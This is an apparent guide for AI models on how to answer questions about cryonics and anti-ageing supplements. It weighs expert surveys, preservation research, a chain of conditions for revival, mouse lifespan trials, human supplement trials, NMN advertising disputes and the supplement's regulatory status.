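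The researchers argue that the low 25.5% shows that the doctors were not simply agreeing with them. This is only partly convincing, since a differently worded question might have produced an even lower estimate. The two surveys also support each other less than independent ones would, because the same three people designed both.

For a third survey, *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 people who work in brain preservation or promote it, and 22 replied. Of these, 81% agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in the connections between neurons and their strengths, compared with 70.5% of the neuroscientists who considered the same statement, so the two groups were not far apart on the basic science. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose this work are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists,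 but most respondents still thought that provably reversible preservation of a whole mammal was decades away. An assistant can cite this survey for what supporters believe, but it should not present its respondents as a neutral panel.

### How "41%" becomes "cryonics may work"

Each time someone has repeated the neuroscientists' figure, they have left out some of its conditions. Respondents considered whether a successfully preserved animal brain would keep enough information to decode, in theory, at least some memories. The paper on doctors describes the result as a 40% chance that preservation under ideal conditions would be "compatible with at least one potential revival method". In his summary, Zeleznikow-Johnston writes that the typical neuroscientist saw a 40% chance that a brain in good condition would keep its long-term memories and "could eventually be uploaded".

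The sentence changes "at least some" memories to the brain's memories in general, and a theoretical possibility to something that could eventually happen. A footnote explains that nobody asked the neuroscientists whether the emulation would be conscious or the same person, but people who repeat the sentence can easily drop the footnote. An advocate could then write "neuroscientists think cryonics may work" without meaning to mislead anyone.

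Headlines changed the doctors' results in a similar way. The headline of the Cryonics Society's *28% of U.S. Physicians Say Brain Revival Possible* uses the 27.9% who found revival at least somewhat plausible and omits the 47.0% who found it implausible. The headline of epocrates' synopsis for clinicians, *1 in 4 doctors say brain preservation after death could work* (2026), is easy to confuse with the 25.5% median, but a quarter of doctors finding revival plausible is different from the typical doctor giving it a one-in-four chance. If three in four doctors thought revival was impossible and the rest were certain it would work, the headline would be true but the median would be zero.

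Academic papers can leave out details too. In the survey, 70.7% of the doctors supported allowing anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots, for dying patients who want better preservation. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* reports this as the view of 70.7% "of U.S. physicians", in a sentence that doesn't mention that the figure comes from 334 paid members of one website.

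An accurate summary of the neuroscientists' views would be: "In a 2024 survey, researchers with ties to brain-preservation organisations asked neuroscientists how likely it was that an animal's brain, successfully preserved by one laboratory method, would keep enough information to decode, in theory, at least some memories. The median answer was 41%, with answers clustered near 10% and 75%. Only about 8% of those contacted replied."

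That is too long for most conversations. A shorter version could be, "Neuroscientists in one survey disagreed about whether even a well-preserved brain would keep readable memories. The survey did not cover whether anyone could be revived." For the doctors, an assistant could say, "In one US survey, the typical doctor gave about a 25% chance that a patient whose brain structure had survived intact might one day be revivable. The odds for a real customer would be lower." Both versions keep the condition that the brain is well preserved, which matters most to someone deciding whether to sign up. If the user wants to rely on the numbers, the assistant can explain how the respondents were sampled and mention the researchers' ties.

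### How far to trust experts about future technology

Experts deserve the most deference on claims they have tested. Their forecasts are weaker evidence, and some philosophers doubt that expertise helps much under uncertainty. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgements in uncertain cases are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'.

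Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Most people had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off. AI researchers came closer but also underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

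Only the leaders of AI companies made forecasts that were mostly too optimistic, and the errors were slight. A cryonics advocate could fairly cite this as a reason not to discount forecasts from interested parties. But those leaders were forecasting the next versions of systems that their own staff were already building. Nobody who runs a cryonics company has comparable knowledge of how a future doctor might repair a brain.

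AI experts have not always underestimated the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a six-year-old survey in which AI researchers predicted when machines would reach 32 milestones, and judged their overall view of progress "just right". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most median forecasts for that year were close. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. Their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low.

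Even if AI experts had always underestimated the pace of progress, neuroscientists might not. AI forecasters could extend a trend, because each new model produced a test score within months. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow largely because he did not know that a recent acceleration would last. There is no comparable series of scores for reviving a brain. Biological experiments also take longer than software tests, since animals have to grow, learn and age. Researchers published a map of the roundworm's roughly 300 neurons and their connections in 1986, yet in 2024 the typical neuroscientist in the survey still expected to wait about two decades for an emulation. Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now.

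AI could still bring emulation sooner than the neuroscientists estimated. They gave their dates in 2024, before most of the progress that Todd describes. Emulation depends heavily on computing and image analysis, and if AI speeds up that work, a human emulation could arrive well before 2125. An assistant should mention this possibility when it gives the date, but it has no good basis for calculating a corrected one.

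Faster progress would affect the 41% and 25.5% figures much less, because both depend largely on whether a preserved brain still contains the information that made up someone's memories. If preservation has destroyed that information, getting better technology sooner will not bring it back.

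## Answering about cryonics as a chain of conditions

Better technology would help with only part of what cryonics requires. A customer comes back to life only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Staff preserve the brain well enough, in the circumstances of a real death.
2. The structure they preserve contains the person's memories and personality.
3. An organisation keeps the brain cold for as long as necessary.
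4. Someone develops a way to revive the person.
5. Someone uses it.

When a user asks "Does cryonics work?", an assistant can take the conditions one at a time. There is a good deal of evidence about the first condition and some about the second and third, while the last two are forecasts.

### How well brains survive preservation

Ice breaks the connections between neurons, so cryonics organisations try to stop it from forming by using vitrification. They pump cryoprotectants, chemicals that replace much of the water in tissue, through the blood vessels, and the brain then cools into a glass instead of freezing. The chemicals are toxic at the necessary concentration, and they also draw water out of the brain.

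The most impressive recovery so far is in slices of mouse brain. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) cooled slices of the hippocampus, a region that forms new memories, in liquid nitrogen and stored them for up to a week. After rewarming, the neurons fired and signalled to one another. The slices also showed long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. Responses grew to 138% of their starting level, compared with 158% in untreated slices, but with so few slices the difference could be due to chance.

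The researchers then vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull. Only one attempt in three produced usable tissue, which they tested in slices, so no whole brain resumed working. They caution that their results have limited implications for cryonics, because their method does not reproduce the damage that occurs around death. In BBC Science Focus' *We’re closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*, German calls the work "a proof of principle in neural cryobiology". He also says it removes the objection that adult brain tissue is too fragile for cryopreservation, which seems fair.

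Users may also have read that researchers at the University of Minnesota cooled pig kidneys to −150 °C with little damage to their function (Phelan, 2026, *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year*). According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, the kidneys produced urine after transplantation into pigs, but the researchers have not yet shown that the kidneys can keep an animal alive for long. This work matters a great deal for transplant medicine but much less for cryonics, because a stored kidney only has to work, while a stored brain also has to keep the connections that make one person different from another. The brain is also harder to preserve because the blood–brain barrier slows the passage of cryoprotectants from the blood into the tissue.

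Water crosses that barrier faster than the chemicals do. As a result, a brain loses at least half its weight during a successful treatment, according to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a sympathetic but critical review of a 2026 paper by the cryobiologist Greg Fahy and colleagues. Fahy's team vitrified rabbit brains and could still see synapses afterwards, but the tissue was so compressed that nerve fibres were hard to follow from one cell to the next. Partly reversing the shrinkage gave clearer images, but reversing it too quickly burst some neurons. The team says it has since solved this problem but has not published the data.

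A common test of preservation is whether researchers can trace the fibres, because these and the synapses where they meet make up a brain's wiring diagram. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, says he started the Brain Preservation Prize as a challenge to cryonics providers such as Alcor. The winner was aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, the method in the neuroscientists' survey. Technicians first pump in aldehydes, which lock proteins in place, then add cryoprotectants and cool the brain. The fixed tissue can tolerate a slow treatment, so it shrinks much less. A pig brain preserved this way won the prize for large mammals in 2018, and anyone can inspect the results in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*.

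The prize was for preserving structure, and the judges did not test memory or revival. Aldehydes kill cells by any current medical standard. Warming a fixed brain will never restart it, so revival would require rebuilding it molecule by molecule or running an emulation of it.

Nectome is a company that wants to offer this kind of preservation to people. *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) reported that it had raised more than $200,000 in deposits when the MIT Media Lab ended its contract. In March 2026, Nectome described a version for pigs that begins after the heart has stopped. The procedure has to start within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, according to Future Timeline (2026). Brains preserved within that time had clear synapses and fibres that researchers could trace in three dimensions. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup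 Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) reports that the company is preparing to offer the process to terminally ill people.

### Preservation after a real death

Few people die with a surgical team ready to start within 14 minutes. The systematic review *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* describes how the brain's small vessels progressively fail once circulation stops, so preservatives reach less and less of the tissue. Some customers die alone or far from their provider, and others face interference. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle warns Alcor's members that relatives, medical staff and coroners have deliberately thwarted people's wishes.

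Merkle thinks delays of up to about 16 hours carry much less risk than delays of days. He cites experiments in which most of the RNA and the common proteins in rat brains remained stable for that long. This is evidence that the molecules last, but a cryonics team also needs working blood vessels to deliver its chemicals.

The human evidence is thin and mixed. Fahy's paper includes brain samples from one person, a 73-year-old man with cancer. His brain was short of oxygen for two days before he died, and the team began pumping in cryoprotectant three hours after his death. An abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation describes "predominantly intact cells, neuropil, and synapses" (neuropil is the tangle of fibres between cell bodies). That is better than many critics would have expected. But the team examined the rehydrated samples only with a light microscope, which cannot show whether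 the fibres are traceable.

A second case, described in *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, went worse. Pathologists removed a woman's brain 20 hours after her death and soaked it in fixative. They could still make out synapses, but the surrounding tissue was full of small cavities.

Providers may also find it hard to tell how well they have preserved a brain. Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues (2026), in *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion*, treated three human brains and one dog's brain with a fixative that contained dehydrating agents. The brains looked acceptable or good to the eye and on scans, but an electron microscope showed distorted cell membranes and shrunken fibres. Andrew McKenzie co-wrote the paper, so hostility towards brain preservation is unlikely to explain the finding. A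 provider's statement that a case "went well" is therefore weak evidence unless someone has examined the tissue closely.

Hayworth supports research on brain preservation, but he calls Alcor (in fact a non-profit) "a small, highly-suspect company" and asks critics to judge the idea separately from what Alcor sells. An assistant should likewise judge what Alcor sells separately from the research, and not treat laboratory results from a pig as evidence about a customer who dies in a hospital at night.

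### Whether structure is enough

Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brain activity stops, and the patients wake up with their memories. Long-term memory must therefore rest on something that persists without activity. German and colleagues extend this argument by showing that signalling in their slices restarted after all molecular movement had stopped. But long-term potentiation is a capacity to learn, and they did not test whether any particular memory had survived. Merkle cites an experiment in which simple animals kept a memory through vitrification. For mammals, the neuroscientists' survey is the best guide to opinion, and it found wide disagreement.

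Advocates also argue that a damaged brain might still be recoverable. They consider a person dead only when the brain's structure is so scrambled that nobody could work out, even in principle, what it used to be, which they call information-theoretic death. *Reading the Unreadable*, an advocate's essay, compares a damaged brain to the scrolls that Vesuvius carbonised, which researchers are now reading with scanners and software. It argues that future technology might infer the missing parts of a brain because brains are redundant and follow rules.

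The comparison is useful because it separates "unreadable today" from "destroyed", but it is less reassuring about memory. Scholars know Greek, so they can tell whether a recovered sentence makes sense. General rules about wiring would help to restore what all brains have in common, but a person's memories lie in how their brain differs from others. Where damage has erased those differences, software could fill the gap with something plausible that never happened to the patient.

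### Storage, repair and someone willing to do it

Cold storage is simple. Merkle estimates that background radiation would take about 6,000 years to deliver a lethal dose. In an earlier paper, *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), he noted that hardly anyone disputes that tissue is stable in liquid nitrogen. The risk comes from the people and money needed to maintain storage. Most of the people cryonics societies froze in the 1960s and early 1970s later thawed. In the worst case, Robert Nelson, who ran a California society, let nine bodies decompose in a cemetery vault in Chatsworth.

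Providers have learned from this. Alcor, founded in 1972, keeps money for storage and revival in a trust that is meant to outlast Alcor itself, and its magazine, Cryonics (2018), describes a second trust to strengthen the arrangement. More than fifty years without a collapse is a good sign, but it is weak evidence that Alcor will last for centuries. An organisation with a 1% chance of failing each year would still have a 58% chance of lasting 54 years, but a 37% chance of lasting 100 years and a 5% chance of lasting 300.

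According to *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, fixed tissue should keep its structure for a long time even if a freezer fails. A customer who chose fixation would worry less about storage, but would need a more advanced kind of revival.

Advocates mostly defend the possibility of revival by arguing from physics. Merkle expects molecular nanotechnology, machines that can move individual atoms and molecules into place, to repair brains eventually. He says no law of physics prevents this and that development is mainly a matter of time. He may be right, but many things that physics allows have never been built, because they were too hard or nobody wanted them enough. Critics can be overconfident too. BioEdge quotes the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks as calling any suggestion of coming back to life "simply snake oil". That fairly describes a company that promises revival, but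 it goes too far as a claim about all future technology.

The last condition gets the least attention. Future doctors would need money, legal permission and a reason to revive strangers from another century, some with advanced dementia. Alcor says revival is fundamental to its mission, which would help if Alcor or its trusts still existed. If the revival were an emulation, people would also disagree about whether it was the same person.

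### What the Society for Cryobiology says

In its 2018 statement, the Society for Cryobiology called cryonics "speculation or hope, not science", but it did not call revival impossible. The society did not discuss how much structure vitrification preserves, and it treated what happens to a person's body after death as a personal choice. According to Cryonics Archive, the society dropped its by-law against promoters of cryonics in December 2017 and replaced it with this milder statement.

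The society's members do not all agree about cryonics. Fahy was its president in 2022–2023, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. Others would rather discuss different uses of the research. ATP-Bio's *From Brain Preservation to Organ Banking* emphasises that the field's most immediate value lies in organs and tissues for transplantation. An assistant should not say that cryobiologists have shown cryonics to be impossible.

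Advocates reply that the objection "not science" is misplaced. Cryonics Archive's *Scientists’ Cryonics FAQ* calls cryonics "a technological proposition, not a new natural phenomenon", and compares it to spaceflight, which engineers could show was possible decades before anyone did it. The FAQ places the burden of proof on whoever contradicts established theory, and argues that cryonics contradicts none.

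This reply answers the objection that revival would break a law of nature, but it doesn't support the claim that revival is likely. Rocket engineers could calculate how much fuel they needed and test small rockets along the way, but nobody has a comparable calculation for repairing a brain. Anyone who says that cryonics will probably work needs evidence beyond its compatibility with known physics.

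### Multiplying the conditions

All five conditions have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each has a 90% chance, the overall chance is about 59%. If each has a 50% chance, the overall chance is about 3%. Someone who finds every step "fairly likely" can still end up with a small overall chance.

Each probability must be conditional on the earlier conditions having been met: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Merkle points out that people go wrong when they multiply the separate probabilities instead. Suppose that civilisation, a cryonics organisation and the money for revival each have a 50% chance of surviving, considered separately. Multiplying these gives 12.5%. But an organisation could hardly survive the collapse of civilisation, so its 50% already includes that risk. If the organisation survives, the money probably will too, say with a 90% chance, so the chance that all three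 survive is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%.

The conditions for cryonics to work affect one another. If current methods preserve memories, evidence for this should accumulate, which would attract money, strengthen the organisations and give researchers a reason to work on revival. Meeting the second condition therefore makes the later ones more likely. However, a slow-moving technology is more likely to arrive within 300 years than within 100, while the brain is less likely to stay cold for that long.

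The table below works through three sets of invented numbers. Only the second row is based on survey data. It uses the neuroscientists' rounded median and their two clusters of answers, which were about well-preserved animal brains.

| Condition, assuming the ones above it | Doubtful | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain is preserved well in practice | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Its structure holds memory and personality | 10% | 40% | 75% |
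| It stays cold long enough | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Revival technology arrives | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Someone uses it on this person | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| **All five** | **0.01%** | **1%** | **26%** |

The hopeful total is about two thousand times the doubtful one, although no single row differs by more than a factor of ten. An assistant that reported "1.1%" would be claiming a precision that nobody has. The table is more useful for finding where two people disagree. A doctor and a cryonicist might agree about storage but differ by a factor of seven on preservation, and they could then look at the evidence on preservation.

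### Do long chains make everything look unlikely?

Some people distrust this method because it can make almost any claim look hopeless. Ten conditions at 90% give 35%, and twenty give 12%. Dividing the same claim into finer steps shouldn't change the total, so each step should get a higher probability. A condition at 90% with two equally likely parts should become two at about 95%. People often don't make this adjustment, because writing 95% or 99% again and again feels overconfident. This error is sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy.

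A chain can also make revival look less likely than it is by leaving out alternative routes. If molecular repair has a 20% chance of being developed and emulation has an independent 15% chance, the chance of getting at least one is 32%, but a critic who listed only repair would count 20%.

Both complaints are correct, but estimating without a chain has its own bias. People tend to overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all happen, and a vivid description of repair machines makes it easy to forget that someone has to keep paying for liquid nitrogen in the meantime. Splitting the claim into conditions makes such requirements harder to overlook. An assistant should use few conditions, estimate each assuming the earlier ones hold, and count every route to the same result. It should also compare the final estimate with a direct guess. If the chain gives 1% and the guess was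 10%, at least one needs revising, and the assistant can look for the source of the disagreement by going through the conditions.

### Merkle's estimate of 85%

Merkle puts the probability that cryonics will work at 85% or higher, and mentions that the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke said "at least 90%". A user may well see these figures without their conditions. Merkle's estimate applies only after "discounting dystopian futures" and assuming that the patient is well preserved, molecular nanotechnology develops more or less as expected, and someone uses it to revive patients.

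Those assumptions cover most of the chain. The main remaining risk is that dementia has already destroyed the person's memories, which Merkle puts at roughly 10%, with wide uncertainty. The 85% is therefore an estimate of the person's chance of survival if nearly everything else goes right.

Merkle's 85% assumes that the brain is well preserved, that it stays cold, that a revival technology is developed, and that someone uses it. With the middle figures from the table, the chance of all four is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 2.7%. Multiplying by 85% gives about 2.3%, so a person can accept Merkle's figure and still think that cryonics will almost certainly fail.

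Merkle would reject those middle figures. He thinks that Alcor is unlikely to fail and that the chance of the technology arriving at some point is "extremely high". He is less confident about preservation, and admits that the assumption of reasonable conditions is "perhaps the most open to question". He also has a stake in the matter, because he has served on the editorial board of Alcor's magazine. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen also defends cryonics, but his paper *The case for cryonics* (2015) argues only that there is a "small, yet non-negligible" chance that it is technically feasible.

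Merkle has another argument that does not depend on the 85% figure. He imagines an experiment in which one group is preserved and a control group is not. The preserved group lives if cryonics works, and everyone dies if it fails, so a preserved person cannot do worse than a buried one, at least on survival. This is reasonable, and it explains why someone might sign up at odds of 1%. But it leaves out the money, the effort and the family's preferences, which a user may care about just as much.

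### A sample answer

Suppose a user with no stated opinion asks, "Does cryonics work?" The left column below is a complete answer, and the right column explains each part.

| Answer | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Probably not for someone preserved today, though nobody can rule it out." | It answers the question first. "Today" matters because methods may improve. |
| "No one has ever revived a person, or any whole mammal, after storage at these temperatures, and nobody currently knows how." | This is the condition that limits all the others. It is also a plain fact, so it needs no hedge. |
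| "Preservation itself has improved. Researchers have kept the fine structure of a pig's brain intact, and in 2026 slices of mouse brain worked again after up to a week of deep cooling." | It gives the supporters' best evidence, and says "pig" and "slices" so that the user does not imagine a revived brain. |
| "Real deaths are harder, because damage begins within minutes and help may take hours to arrive." | It separates the laboratory's best result from what a customer can expect. |
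| "Neuroscientists disagree about whether even a well-preserved brain would keep readable memories." | It reports the disagreement and leaves out the 41%, which users could mistake for the odds of revival. |
| "An organisation would then have to keep you cold for decades or centuries, and someone would have to invent a way to revive you and choose to use it." | It states the last three conditions without mocking them. |
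| "My own rough estimate is about 1%, but it rests on guesses about future technology. Other people's assumptions could put it far lower, or above 20%." | It labels the estimate as the assistant's own, and shows how uncertain it is. |
| "I would raise it a lot if someone revived a small mammal with its memories, or if close study of ordinary human cases showed intact wiring." | It tells the user which news would matter. The kidney transplants, for example, would change the estimate only slightly. |

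If the user wants a shorter answer, the first two rows and the estimate are enough. If the developer does not want the assistant to give its own probabilities, the assistant could replace the estimate with "The odds look low, and nobody can calculate them reliably."

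## Answering about life-extension supplements by grade of evidence

Supplements are easier to test than cryonics, so advocates can cite a real study for almost every popular product. Some of those studies are much more useful than others to someone deciding whether to buy the product, so an assistant needs to look at what the researchers measured and in whom.

### Seven rungs of evidence

| Evidence | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
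|---|---|---|
| Cells in a dish | The substance changes a process linked to ageing | Whether enough of it reaches those cells in a living body |
| Short-lived animals, such as worms and flies | A whole animal can live longer on it | Whether mammals respond in the same way |
| Mice in one laboratory | It can lengthen a mammal's life under those conditions | Whether the breed, the housing or luck produced the result |
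| Mice at several sites | The effect survives a change of laboratory | Whether it works in people, and at what dose |
| Human biomarkers, such as a molecule in the blood | It does something in the human body | Whether anyone is healthier as a result |
| Human health outcomes, such as strength or heart attacks | People benefit in a way they care about | Whether they live longer |
| Human lifespan | People live longer | Who benefits most, and why |

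Results at the lower grades of evidence can vary a lot. *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species* reports that the drug rapamycin lengthened worms' lives by 9% in one experiment and raised their maximum lifespan by 29% in another that used a different strain.

It is easy to read too much into biomarkers because they come from people. Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026), in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, compare the usual "biological age" scores to a car's odometer. One reading shows roughly how far the car has gone, but not whether it has slowed down. To find out whether a pill slows ageing, researchers would need at least two readings, probably years apart, and a group of people who did not take the pill. A rise in NAD+ after taking NMN shows even less, only that the body absorbed the supplement and used it.

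A high grade of evidence means that researchers have run a demanding test, which the product may have failed. Vitamin D has been tested at the highest grade and did poorly, while rapamycin has done very well in mice but has hardly been tested near that grade. An assistant should give both the kind of test and the result.

### The Interventions Testing Program

Most claims that a substance lengthens life in mice come from a single laboratory. Austad and colleagues list common weaknesses in such studies. Some use one inbred strain, so the drug may only be treating a disease that strain is prone to. In others, the untreated mice die unusually young, which makes the treated ones look long-lived.

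The US National Institute on Aging set up the Interventions Testing Program, or ITP, to avoid these problems. Each year it invites researchers to suggest substances. Three laboratories, in Maine, Michigan and Texas, feed the selected substances to genetically varied mice of both sexes. They use enough mice to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, even if one laboratory produces no data. They publish every result.

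The table gives some of the changes in median lifespan, the age by which half the mice have died.

| Substance | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin, a prescription drug | 23% longer | 26% longer |
| 17-α-estradiol, a form of oestrogen | 19% longer | No effect |
| Epicatechin, found in cocoa | About 5% longer | No clear effect |
| Glycine, an amino acid sold as a supplement | Slightly longer (under 5%) | Slightly longer (under 5%) |
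| Nicotinamide riboside, which the body turns into NAD+ | No clear effect | No clear effect |

*Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* (Strong, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 of the first 60 substances lengthened life in mice of at least one sex, and that three of the next six did so in males, for a total of 17 of 66, or about a quarter. Austad and colleagues put the success rate of experts' suggestions lower, at under 20%, and see no evidence yet that language models choose better. Five of the first 60 substances shortened the lives of females. An assistant can start from the fact that most substances specialists think promising enough to propose do not make mice live longer.

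The ITP retested six of its successful treatments at different doses or for different lengths of time. All worked again except aspirin, which was retested at higher doses.

Nicotinamide riboside (NR) shows why testing at three sites is better than testing at one. An earlier study had found that old mice lived about 5% longer on it. *17‐a‐estradiol late in life extends lifespan in aging UM‐HET3 male mice* (Harrison, Strong and colleagues, 2021) reports the ITP's test of NR. Compared with untreated mice, females given NR had lifespans 10% longer in Maine, 7% shorter in Michigan and 3% shorter in Texas. The Maine and Michigan differences were each statistically significant. If only the Maine laboratory had run the experiment, sellers could now advertise that NR made female mice live 10% longer. With the three sites combined, median lifespan did not change in females and was 3% lower in males,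 a difference that could be due to chance.

A null result from the ITP has limits too, because the programme usually tests one dose first and could easily miss a true effect of 5%. Jiang, Gelfond and colleagues (2024), in *The Gehan test identifies life-extending compounds overlooked by the log-rank test*, reanalysed the data with a test that gives more weight to early deaths, and found effects for green tea extract and several other substances that the standard test had missed. Some of these effects may be real, but researchers who apply more tests to the same mice will also find more effects by chance.

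### Resveratrol, NAD+ boosters and taurine

Resveratrol, a compound in red wine, made yeast live up to 70% longer in a 2003 experiment. Three years later, researchers reported that it improved the survival of mice on a high-fat diet. The Interventions Testing Program (ITP) then gave it to mice on a normal diet, and they did not live longer. Trials in people have been small, with mixed results. An assistant can fairly say that resveratrol looked promising in weaker studies but did not extend lifespan in a more rigorous one.

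NMN is harder to summarise. Kane, Chellappa and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term NMN treatment increases lifespan and healthspan in mice*, found that NMN raised the median lifespan of females by 8.5% but did not lengthen the lives of males. Both sexes became less frail. This is encouraging, but NR, which raises NAD+ by a closely related route, failed to extend lifespan at three sites, so the NMN result needs the same kind of test. Advocates can reply that the ITP's dose of NR was wrong. Harrison and colleagues found about four times as much nicotinamide, a breakdown product of NR, in treated mice as in the others, so the animals had absorbed the supplement, though this does not show that the dose was the best one.

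The evidence on NMN now includes human trials of health outcomes, but they have shown little benefit so far. *Safety and Metabolism-Related Outcomes of Oral Nicotinamide Mononucleotide Supplementation in Adults* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 randomised trials lasting 14 days to 24 weeks and found no significant effect on weight, blood sugar, cholesterol or systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading). The lower number fell slightly, but when researchers check about a dozen outcomes, one may well change by chance.

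Reviewers disagree about the effects on muscle function. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* describes two systematic reviews that found no significant improvement in grip strength, walking speed or similar measures, and a 2025 analysis of nine studies that found better muscle function in middle-aged and older people. An assistant that retrieves only one of these reviews will sound much more certain than it should.

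The case for taurine came from a 2023 study in which Singh and colleagues reported that mice given it lived 10–12% longer, and that its level in the blood falls with age in mice, monkeys and people. *Age-Dependent Changes in Taurine, Serine, and Methionine Release in the Frontal Cortex* repeats the figure for older people, a fall of as much as 80%. The decline made the mouse result seem relevant to humans, because a supplement would replace what they were losing.

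The claim that taurine declines with age has not held up well. *Experimental Evidence Against Taurine Deficiency as a Driver of Aging in Humans* compared 137 men aged 20 to 93 and found no association between taurine in the blood and age, muscle mass or strength. A larger 2025 study from the US National Institutes of Health found that levels stayed the same or rose with age. These findings remove a reason to expect taurine to help people, but they do not refute the mouse experiment, since a substance could lengthen life even where there was no deficiency. An assistant that said "scientists debunked taurine" would therefore be overstating the evidence.

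According to *Targeting multiple hallmarks of mammalian aging with combinations of interventions*, one study found that fisetin, a plant compound, increased the median lifespan of mice by 17%, but the ITP could not reproduce the result.

### Large human trials of vitamin D and omega-3

In the VITAL trial, 25,871 older US adults received vitamin D, omega-3 fatty acids from fish oil, both, or placebos for a median of 5.3 years. Manson and colleagues reported in 2019 that neither supplement significantly reduced cancer or the trial's combined measure of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. During the trial, 978 participants died. The death rate on vitamin D was 0.99 times the placebo rate, with a plausible range from 0.87 to 1.12, and the rate on omega-3 was 1.02 times.

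Given these numbers, an assistant can say firmly that vitamin D is unlikely to lengthen life much over about five years for a typical older adult who is not deficient. It could still help over several decades, or in people who are deficient.

Omega-3 also shows how two good trials can produce opposite headlines. In 2025, researchers on DO-HEALTH, a European trial, reported that a gram a day had slowed several biological-age scores in 777 older Swiss people by three to four months over three years. VITAL tested a similar dose and found no reduction in deaths. An assistant can explain that a user who wants to live longer should give more weight to the VITAL result, because it concerns survival rather than a biomarker.

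### Rapamycin as a contrast

Rapamycin is a prescription drug, not a supplement. Doctors use it to suppress parts of the immune system so that transplant patients don't reject a new organ. It is a useful comparison because its results in mice are much stronger than those of any supplement discussed here. It extends the lives of both male and female mice, even when treatment begins in late middle age.

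Rapamycin seems to do more than prevent cancer, which kills about 80% of the ITP's mice. Austad and colleagues describe a study of 22-month-old mice in which the drug reduced nine of the ten age-related changes measured in various organs. Five of the reductions were statistically significant.

Yet the same scientists, who have spent years on this research, write that no drug is known to slow ageing in humans. In PEARL, a trial that gave just over 100 people rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks, the drug did not significantly reduce abdominal fat, the main outcome. The best result in mice has not yet led to a proven benefit in people, so an 8.5% increase in the lifespan of female mice is a weak reason to buy NMN.

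### Sellers and convinced users

Some people who praise NMN sell it, and others have just read about it and believe in it. In 2018 the biologist David Sinclair asked the public for $30,000 to test NMN in mice, in an appeal titled *Can NMN Increase Longevity?*, and 321 backers pledged $75,285. They paid for an experiment that could have proved them wrong, as one would hope supporters of a fringe claim would. Sinclair was later one of the scientists who reported the 8.5% increase. The non-profit that hosted the appeal, which says it has no products to sell, headlined its report *NMN Increases Lifespan in Female Mice*, which is more careful than many news stories because it names both the species and the sex.

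Sellers have a reason to be less careful. Niagen Bioscience sells NR as Tru Niagen and advertised it as "clinically proven" to raise NAD+, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Niagen Modify or Discontinue Certain Tru Niagen NAD+* (2026). A rival seller complained, and in May 2026 an advertising industry appeal panel recommended that Niagen drop this claim, along with its anti-ageing claims and customer testimonials about real-life improvements. The panel found that many of the advertisements claimed health benefits based on effects in cells, without proper support, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Recommends Niagen Modify or Discontinue Certain Tru Niagen* (2026). Niagen said it was disappointed but would comply.

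When a user quotes a seller, the assistant should check whether the cited trial used the seller's product at the dose sold, and what the trial measured. When a user says that NMN has given her more energy, the assistant has no reason to doubt that she feels better. It can explain that she can't know how she would have felt without NMN, and that people given placebos often report more energy too.

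### Why legal sale is no evidence of benefit

Companies can legally sell NMN as a supplement in the United States. In November 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said they could not, because US law excludes a substance from the category of supplements if drug research on it was authorised before anyone sold it as a supplement. The agency reversed its position in September 2025, citing evidence that companies were selling NMN in the US as early as 2017, before the drug research was authorised (letter quoted in NutraIngredients, *FDA declares NMN lawful in dietary supplements*, 2025). It confirmed the change to two suppliers in December 2025 (NutraIngredients, *FDA reinstates NDI status of NMN with new letters to ingredient players*, 2025).

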